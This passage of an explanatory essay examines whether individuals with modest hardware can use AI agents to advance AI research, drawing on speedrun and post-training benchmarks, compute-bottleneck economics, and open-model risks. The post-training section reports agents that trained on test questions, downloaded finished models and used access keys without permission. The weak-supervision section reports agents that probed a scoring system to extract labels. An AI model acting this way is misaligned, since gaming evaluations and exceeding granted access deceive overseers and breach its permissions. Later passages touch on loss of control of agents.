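| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 12% | 12.3% | 1.1 | $900 |

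K3's result is the most important one for individuals because K3 did better than every closed model except Anthropic's two newest, on the kind of server that one person can rent for a few days. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.7, had closed only 7.2% of the gap. The other open-weight models were far behind K3, and the newer GLM 5.3 did not produce a valid record. As of August, the evidence that open-weight models could do research on this task came mostly from K3.

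The scores are also noisy. Two runs of the same model with the same software were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, equivalent to 8 percentage points of the gap. The ten-step difference between K3 and Opus 5 is therefore not meaningful, but the 204-step difference between K3 and Fable 5 probably is. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after a day, so the final figures show what a model can do on a good attempt. K3 closed 52.2% of the gap with Prime Intellect's own agent software and 45.8% in its best run with Moonshot's, a difference that could easily be luck. *Prime Agent* (2026), a paper on Prime Intellect's software, compares it with alternatives for K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 and finds that the choice of software made little difference compared with the noise.

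### Why some runs did better

Almost all the models in the August study found similar ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments. A change that saves ten training steps is hard to detect in a single run, because the loss also depends on the random starting point. Weaker models often tried an idea once and dropped it, or took a crash caused by their own bug as evidence that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way.

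Stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times and did all eight repeats only when the result looked promising. They also revisited earlier decisions. K3 deleted two components that had helped it set its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

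Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs clustered near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that results varied a little even from the same starting point. This variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent can detect smaller gains without using more compute by comparing two versions from a shared starting point. The models ranked in the same order even when Prime Intellect compared them after the same number of experiments, so the leaders weren't ahead simply because they ran more experiments.

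This is good news for someone with little hardware, because careful experiments make better use of the same chips. Less encouragingly, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new technique, and Prime Intellect cannot tell whether the contest or the models caused this. An agent can still get far by combining known methods, especially if its owner only wants to catch up with others, but overtaking them is more likely to require something new.

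### The full bill for one run

Renting chips for K3's run would cost about $3,000. Prime Intellect usually ran three attempts for the first day, which would add about $1,650, for a total of around $4,600. Fable 5's run would cost about $8,800 on the same basis. The average training run in the May experiment used 1.4 H200-hours, or about $6, so someone with one rented chip could do around 17 a day, which is slow but enough to try a few ideas properly.

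The researcher model, K3, would add to the $3,000 cost of the experiments. In similar experiments by METR, the model accounted for roughly 10–30% of the total bill, which here would mean an extra $300 to $1,300. The model's share could be higher on a single server, because METR's agents had four times as many chips. These figures assume that the owner buys K3's output from a company. To keep the work private, the owner would need sixteen more H200s to run K3 at full quality, which would cost about $5,900 for the same 3.6 days. The total would then be about three times the cost of the experiments alone.

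### Are agents good value?

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with human researchers using an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to progress quickly and then run out of useful ideas, while people progress more steadily. An agent would therefore achieve more than people on budgets below its horizon and less on budgets above it.

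METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve results on the speedrun's main track. It interviewed two of the most productive contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind other entries. Both methods suggested that people need very roughly 16 hours to cut training time by 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then had six closed models start from the record of March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train. Each model had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest. Its first $3,300 bought an improvement of roughly 1.3%, about as much as the same money spent on people. Its whole run gained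 only about 1.5%, while METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have gained 4%.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's $2,500 estimate excludes about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas, so the true human cost may well be higher.

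Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its software encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to so many chips. Human contributors used far less computing. The two METR interviewed had set 25 records between them. Each had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their entries, working mostly on a single chip. One of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

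That remark suggests compute is not the only bottleneck at this scale. A capable person needs little hardware, while current agents make up for weaker ideas by running many more experiments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best agents' ideas good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. An agent with ideas as good as the best contributors' would achieve much more with one rented chip.

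Intology, a start-up that aims to automate research, ran Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch on the speedrun for *NanoGPT-Bench*. They recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access, and the human progress had taken five months. Here too, the agents spent most of their compute tuning settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but they tended not to carry them out.

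Fable 5's 81.7%, Opus 4.8's 1.5% and this 9.3% measure different things. The August agents started well short of the human record, so they could make large gains with known methods. METR's agents started from a script that people had been improving for almost two years, and they had to make it faster as well as better. Newer models also account for some of the difference, since METR did not test Fable 5, Opus 5 or K3. Progress beyond the current record will probably be closer to METR's figures, though those may already be too low for the newest models.

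Agents had already contributed to real records by then. In METR's history of the main track, 4 of the 77 records up to March 2026 are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but one of the agents noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a fault that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR does not know how much human help or computing the agents needed. All of the speedrun results, even Fable 5's, belong to the script-tuning grade.

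### Agents that improve open models

PostTrainBench, the post-training test mentioned earlier, covers the next level of research, improving an existing open model. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets ten hours and one H100 GPU to train a raw open model with 1 to 4 billion parameters. It has to find its own data and choose its own training method, without starter code or human help. The final score is an average over four models and seven benchmarks.

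In March 2026, models trained by agents were still far behind the developers' own versions overall, but they could already do better on one narrow skill. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version (*PostTrainBench*). The agent could concentrate on that one test, while a developer has to make a model useful for many purposes.

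Scores have risen quickly from 23.2% in March. According to Clark in *Import AI 468*, Opus 5 had reached 34.1% and Fable 5 41.8% by August. Intology's research software, Locus, raised Opus 5's score to 44.7%, so better software made a large difference here, unlike in the speedrun. Clark expects an agent to pass the developers' score of 51.1% before the end of 2026.

Intology also ran a version of the test without the ten-hour limit. With over 4,000 H100-hours, Locus scored 51.6% and beat Alibaba's official release of Qwen3-1.7B. Opus 4.8 scored 44.3% on this version and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 42.7%, so the open model was much closer to Opus 4.8 than in the speedrun. A server with eight H100s would take about three weeks to supply 4,000 H100-hours, which is somewhat beyond modest hardware.

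Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench* puts the chip cost of a normal attempt at about $30 for each combination of model and benchmark. The researcher model can easily cost more. A full evaluation cost between $600 and $750 with Claude Opus 4.6 but less than $35 with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. At about $3 per H100-hour, Intology's 4,000 hours would come to $12,000. *Athanor* (2026) gives about the same figure, including the researcher model, for a system in which agents carried out post-training from start to finish with public data.

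The agents sometimes cheated. *PostTrainBench* describes some that trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. Someone working at home would mainly risk being misled, since a model trained on the test questions looks much better than it is. The organisers checked the August results for this kind of cheating, and an individual would have to check their own results too.

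### When agents settle on the same ideas

Anthropic's project on weak supervision, usually discussed as an AI safety result, was also research on small open models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak supervisor and one with 4 billion as the strong student. The task was to train the student to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer, using only the supervisor's unreliable labels. Each training run took less than two hours. However, the nine research agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6.

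The scores of 97% for the agents and 23% for two people overstate how much better the agents were at research. The people only tuned four published methods, while the agents had much more working time and could develop their own. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their work to the final test.

The AI agents exploited the scoring system in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

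The agents' best method also helped on mathematics and programming problems, while another helped on mathematics but failed on programming. Anthropic tried one of the agents' other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, but the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The project therefore reached the same grade as PostTrainBench.

When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers. They made faster progress and reached a higher final score when people gave each of them a different, loosely described direction. *Athanor* likewise identifies the narrow range of agents' ideas as the clearest limit once they can carry out the work. One person can easily reduce this weakness by writing nine short research directions. If a hobbyist simply starts more copies of the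 same agent, the benefit will grow more slowly than the number of copies.

### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026 an open-weight model improved itself without a closed model's help. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 models edit their own weights in a programming session and showed them their graded answers to mathematics problems. Training normally uses gradients, which are calculations of how to change each weight to reduce error. The researchers blocked gradients, so each model had to work out its own changes and write code to make them. It could run itself 20 times to examine its internal activity or to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems.

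In eight sessions, the 27-billion-parameter model could check an edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in three. The best edit, which increased a single setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type, raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. After this edit, fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from fixing a specific fault rather than from making the model better at mathematics overall.

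Even when the model succeeded, it made some poor choices. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues damaged part of a copy of the model so badly that the copy solved no problems, then had the model repair it. The model found the damaged part, where one weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and limited the extreme values there. But it also changed 19 healthy parts. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems. Changing only the damaged part would have raised this to 55%, close to the original's 58.5%.

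Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve any problems in its own tests. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models mostly added random noise to their weights, whereas the largest model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, so this is limited evidence about the size at which the ability appears.

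The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one chip. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is too big for a gaming card, but renting a large enough chip for that long would cost tens of dollars at most. No outside party could have refused or monitored the work, because the same downloadable model both did the research and was the model being improved.

This experiment also improved an existing open model, and it comes closer to recursive self-improvement than the others do. But the loop was incomplete, because every session started from the original weights and the improved model never became the editor. Fan and colleagues also measured whether the model had become better at mathematics problems, not at improving models.

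## Whether small experiments can improve large models

Step 4 of the diffusion argument is that small-scale research will produce gains that matter for highly capable systems. This happened with the transformer, whose inventors used as much computing as a rented eight-chip server could now supply in a few hours. But developers with the most compute gained the most from it, and other ideas that work well in small models help less in larger ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this transfer from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself. An individual's prospects also depend on how much anyone can discover with little compute for experiments.

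### Where research compute goes

Large laboratories spend far more on finding out what works than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings show research compute spending of $141 million and $216 million, respectively, over a year. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models.

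The estimates are rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Spending also overstates the share of computation that goes into experiments, because chips sit idle more often between short runs and while researchers fix bugs.

A company that already knows what worked for its rivals could skip much of this exploration. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, but only MiniMax clearly did. Anyone trying to discover something new still has to explore. MiniMax and Z.ai, both much poorer than OpenAI, each spent over $100 million on exploration in a year. They may have run more experiments than they needed, but they had good reason not to waste the money.

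### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe the compute bottleneck with this formula:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight given to compute. ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute, which economists usually report as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is below 0, compute and labour are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If ρ is above 0, either can partly replace the other. If ρ is 0, the formula has the same form as Greenblatt's, in which extra labour always helps but by less and less.

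Suppose an individual has 1 unit of experiment compute, while a laboratory has 100,000 units of compute and 100,000 units of labour. With α = 0.5, the laboratory's pace is 100,000 for any value of ρ.

At ρ = −0.5, the individual's pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.5)^−2. As L grows, the second term approaches zero, so the pace approaches 0.5^−2 = 4. In general, unlimited labour yields a pace of at most 4K. An individual with unlimited free AI researchers would still progress at 1/25,000 of the laboratory's pace.

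At ρ = 0.2, there is no such ceiling. An individual with as much labour as the laboratory would have a pace of about 5,000, a twentieth of the laboratory's. To match the laboratory's pace, the individual would need about 2.5 million units of labour, 25 times as much as the laboratory has. The table gives the individual's pace for these and two other values of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 100,000 units of labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
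|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | Just under 4 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5,033 | No ceiling |

These figures overstate what an individual could do because they leave out the compute needed for labour. AI agents doing research need inference compute, and an individual has little of that either. With 1 unit of labour and 1 unit of experiment compute, the individual's pace is 1 at every value of ρ, so how well labour can replace compute makes no difference to someone equally short of both. It matters more to someone whose labour needs unusually little compute or is unusually good for the size of their machine, such as a skilled person with better ideas than current agents have.

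### What the laboratories' spending shows

Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two are substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6.

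Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Chips became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. The companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

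The two versions differ on whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier training runs do. If they do, individuals are in a very weak position. Even if researchers could learn everything they needed from runs a thousandth the size of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run, each would take the eight-chip server about a year.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Wu's later estimate with Denain that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed, both results could be wrong, especially the one for near-frontier experiments, because fixing the ratio amounts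 to assuming that the number of these experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

### Reasons to expect a weak bottleneck

Without good data on AI research, sceptics of rapid self-improvement have borrowed values of ρ from other industries, such as manufacturing. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these values, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, exaggerate the compute bottleneck. Taken literally, most of them imply that unlimited superhuman researchers working with today's compute could speed up AI progress by only 2 to 100 times.

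Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and doubts one below 30. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and improve every part of the training software. A washing-machine factory has much less room to improve in these ways. The industrial studies also tend to cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Over longer periods, businesses also find new ways of working that make better use of whatever is abundant.

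Better algorithms can also relieve the bottleneck directly. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number doesn't rise because the frontier moves too. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on frontier experiments alone. It is weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew a lot over the same period.

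In what Forethought labels a rough research note, Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

With a value in that range, a laboratory could speed up about 30-fold or more before its compute held it back. It would help an individual much less. At ρ = −0.2, even unlimited labour would leave the individual in the example at about 1/3,000 of the laboratory's original pace, and the laboratory would be speeding up too. A weak compute bottleneck therefore supports the claim that the leaders could accelerate more than the claim that outsiders could catch up.

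People who do this research gave more cautious answers than Davidson. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each think 30 times as fast as a person, which would increase labour 900-fold. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 2 to 20 times.

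With α = 0.5, speed-ups of 2 and 20 correspond to ρ of about −1 and −0.07. None of the five researchers expected the 30-fold speed-up that the formula gives at ρ = 0. The sample is very small, though, and they were guessing about a situation nobody had experienced.

Their views on small experiments differed widely. One thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 5%, while another expected a tenfold speedup. They also pointed out that the main constraint on small experiments is often the time it takes to write the code. Coding agents have since reduced that time, which helps individuals because small experiments are the only kind they can run.

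### How much work agents can do at once

Laboratories may not be able to make full use of their advantage. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard growth models put no limit on the speed of progress if there are enough researchers. In practice, two teams that run the same experiment learn little more than one team would. Some work also has to happen in sequence. Each step of a training run starts from the weights produced by the previous step, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

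Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers divide and coordinate work and combine the results, such as software for managing teams of agents. Progress then depends on either the amount of research effort or the ability to use it in parallel, whichever is scarcer. If this ability improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, self-improvement could accelerate as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly, the acceleration takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

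These limits would affect a laboratory with a million agents long before they affected a hobbyist with ten, so the gap in progress may be much smaller than the gap in resources. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model by raising research effort to a power of at most 1. If that power were 0.5, a laboratory with 100,000 times the research effort would progress only about 316 times as fast. The 0.5 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the power for large teams of AI agents. In Anthropic's project on weak supervision, even nine agents tended to settle on the same few ideas.

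An individual can also complete fewer rounds of trial and error in a year than a laboratory, because a small machine takes longer to run each experiment. A laboratory can spread many training runs across hundreds of chips and use the results the same day, while the individual waits a week or more. The laboratory keeps this advantage even if many of its agents duplicate one another's work.

### Gains that grow with scale

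A discovery made on a small machine also has to work in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues found less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency at small scale, but estimated a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated their results to the much larger training runs of 2023. Two changes accounted for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. The other changes they included together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

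Small experiments were enough to discover the transformer and see that it was promising, although its advantage turned out to be much greater at larger scales. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training all the models in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The eight-chip server from the earlier calculation could do the same computation in about three and a half hours.

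Small experiments have misled researchers about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small size of the models tested.

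A change whose benefit grows with scale may help a small model only slightly, or even make it worse. Someone with one graphics card might discover such a change and discard it. Larger developers can also miss it, but they can afford to test more doubtful ideas on larger models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and it considers their conclusions about runs up to 100,000 times larger suggestive but not decisive. It also argues that better data explains much of what people have called algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports this with small training runs that compare the datasets and model designs of 2019 with newer ones. Newer datasets are much larger, and their makers select text more carefully, for example by training a separate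 program to predict which pages will improve a model.

A person with one server can test a data filter of this kind, but here too the result may not carry over to a large model. A strict filter that helps a small model may leave too little text to train a large one, in which case the developer has to let lower-quality pages back in.

Barnett's broader survey is more encouraging for small groups. It covers 36 innovations that Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. About half came from papers whose experiments used no more hardware than eight H100s, which is within the range of modest hardware. However, the survey counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. It leaves out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute, and many later tests at larger scales. It also can't cover methods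 that closed laboratories have kept secret.

Barnett finds that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding ideas that needed almost no computing. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will require hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Some of this growth may only reflect researchers using the larger machines they have, so it doesn't prove that smaller experiments have stopped working.

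### Muon, from a small contest to large models

The best recent example of a small experiment improving large models is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan developed in 2024 for the nanoGPT speedrun. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the size of the change to each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at a time, evening out the planned change so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Moonshot used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

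Researchers disagree about how much of Muon's benefit remains in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 carefully tuned optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much training text as Muon and the other leading methods to reach the same loss in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as much in the largest. The paper also found that many earlier claims of a twofold gain relied on a badly tuned version of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

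*Muon* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. Muon needed about half as many FLOP as AdamW, and its advantage grew slightly with model size. The experiments reused settings from AdamW and tuned each optimizer less thoroughly, so differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) also reports that ordinary Muon is only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. But a modified version stayed 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version still finished with a lower loss than AdamW, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. This suggests that further work can recover some of the benefit an idea loses at larger scales.

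Muon also works well with large batches, an advantage that is hard to see on a small machine. A batch is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. Larger batches let a company spread a training run over more chips, which is of little use to someone with only one. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, where Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches twice as large.

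A small test at home could even have led someone to give up on Muon, if they had timed only the standard version. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons that gave both the same amount of data. But on language models, AdamW was ahead after the same amount of training time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of that time in the standard version. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite evidence that a better implementation can reduce this overhead to less than 10%.

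Muon shows that step 4 can hold for a contest anyone can enter. But companies with large clusters had to adapt the method and prove its value in big models, and they kept most of the benefit because they train the biggest models. A saving of 10–50% is worth millions of dollars to them, but it doesn't noticeably reduce a 100,000-fold gap in compute.

### Research that may not need large tests

Pretraining research needs large experiments most, because a new design or data mixture may show its full effect only in a long, expensive run. Other kinds of research are easier to do on a small budget.

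Some innovations make existing calculations faster. A researcher can check directly that a faster program gives the same answers, without training a whole model. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's survey needed almost no FLOP, often for this reason. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Developing FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute a central step of the transformer, took the equivalent of only two or three.

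More efficient inference is particularly useful to an individual, who can then get more work from an automated researcher on the same machine. These gains are limited, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a program already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Individuals are also well placed to improve agent software, meaning the instructions, tools and procedures that surround a model. They can test ideas on a frontier model through its developer's service, so their findings do not have to transfer from a small model to a large one. One of Forethought's interviewees expected abundant labour to find much better agent software. So far, better software has helped a lot on PostTrainBench but made little difference in the speedrun. A laboratory can copy a successful method, or train its next model to work that way without the extra software.

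Post-training falls somewhere in between. An interviewee said fine-tuning takes a small fraction of a laboratory's compute and is limited more by a shortage of talent than by compute. But some methods only work on models that are already capable. Another researcher cited training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Experiments on a weak model could therefore miss a valuable method.

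Open-weight models make this less of a problem, since a researcher can start with a strong model that someone else has paid to pretrain. The researcher still needs hardware with enough memory to train the model, which takes more than running it. Success on an open model also doesn't guarantee success at a laboratory, as happened with Anthropic's weak-supervision project. Laboratories are spending more on post-training by trial and error, so research on it may come to need larger experiments.

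There is also disagreement about how far these less compute-intensive kinds of research can go. Davidson sees them as alternative routes, so progress can continue as long as one of them needs little compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that the parts depend on one another. Suppose two necessary stages of building a model each take half of the total compute. If agents eliminated the compute needed for one stage, the total would only halve. AI assistance could then cause a burst of progress that stalled once the slower part became the limit. Similarly, an individual who became very good at post-training would still be limited by the base models other people provide.

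### An experiment that could decide the matter

Experiments could answer some of these questions much better than company accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour, and asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, also proposes random compute budgets, along with tests of whether algorithms from small training runs work in large ones. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making nanoGPT training more efficient, to see when the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

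The most direct test of step 4 would combine these ideas. Researchers could ask copies of the same AI model to improve a training method, randomly assigning each copy a budget ranging from one chip for a week to hundreds of chips. They would vary inference compute separately. An independent team would then use each agent's best method to train models 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large as those in the smallest experiments. The team would have to tune the original method as carefully as the new ones, or it could repeat the mistake that Wen, Hall and colleagues found in earlier comparisons of optimizers.

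The agents' results at different budgets would show how well labour can replace compute. The larger runs would show how much of each improvement remained at large scale, and whether the methods that were best at small scale were still the best. If methods found on the one-chip budget did about as well in the largest models as those found on bigger budgets, that would strongly support step 4. If most of the one-chip methods' gains disappeared, individuals would need someone with much more compute to test which of their ideas worked in large models.

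A government or a large foundation could afford such a test. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, 1% of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run, would take about 700,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or about $3 million at Featherless's price of $4.29 an hour. Testing ten methods against the original would cost around $33 million. As Ho and Whitfill point out, a test at full frontier scale needs the compute of a frontier training run, so it would require the help of a large laboratory. A laboratory that found a method that worked at that scale would have a strong commercial reason to keep the result to itself.

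## What someone behind the frontier could still do

A person who improves open models on one server will probably stay behind the large laboratories, and so won't take control of the frontier from them. But that person can gain abilities that only the laboratories had a few months or a year earlier. How much this matters depends on whether causing a particular harm requires a better system than other people have, or only one that is good enough to cause it.

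### Harms that need a lead and harms that don't

A company trying to drive out its rivals, or a government trying to win a war, needs an advantage over opponents who also have AI. The advantage disappears when the opponents catch up. Someone with GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have made a fortune from automated writing, but someone using it today would lose their customers to anyone with a current model. For the same reason, an individual with a downloaded model is unlikely to overpower a large laboratory or a state.

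Other harms need only a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon can still do so after somebody builds a better model. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, still works on a hospital computer that nobody has updated. And someone who runs an unsupervised agent can lose control of it, however carefully the laboratories watch theirs.

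In its reply to the July open letter, Anthropic says its main concern is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the US has and use them to gain permanent military superiority. Open weights hardly affect this danger, since the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army. Anthropic's secondary concern is the use of models for cyber or biological attacks, and it thinks open weights may add to that risk.

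Defenders can raise the capability an attacker needs. Software becomes harder to break into when its developers use better models to find and fix flaws. This is harder in biology, where people stay just as vulnerable to a virus until someone develops a vaccine or treatment. A runaway agent would also have to buy or steal computing power that better-funded users with stronger models want too. That competition might stop it from growing, but it could do damage before then.

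Research on a small machine can instead lower the capability an attacker's model needs. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, describes how the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings by Mythos Preview using ordinary Claude models and better agent software. The start-up Aisle claims to have matched Mythos on some open-source code with widely available models. Rediscovering a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, so such comparisons may overstate the older models' ability. Still, an individual can afford to improve agent software, which can make a dangerous ability available before any developer releases a stronger open model.

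### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an American company, OpenBrain, that uses automated research to reach superintelligence within about three years. A Chinese company is close behind, and open models play almost no part.

The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, by the same person as *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, objects to this omission. It assumes that open models stay about a year behind the frontier. In the scenario, a frontier model of February 2028 can plan the creation of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If the assumption holds, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. OpenBrain also worries in 2027 about losing control of its own systems, and a year later people with no safeguards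 would be running equally capable ones. The post questions how such a system could be terrifying when it first appears but not worth mentioning a year later.

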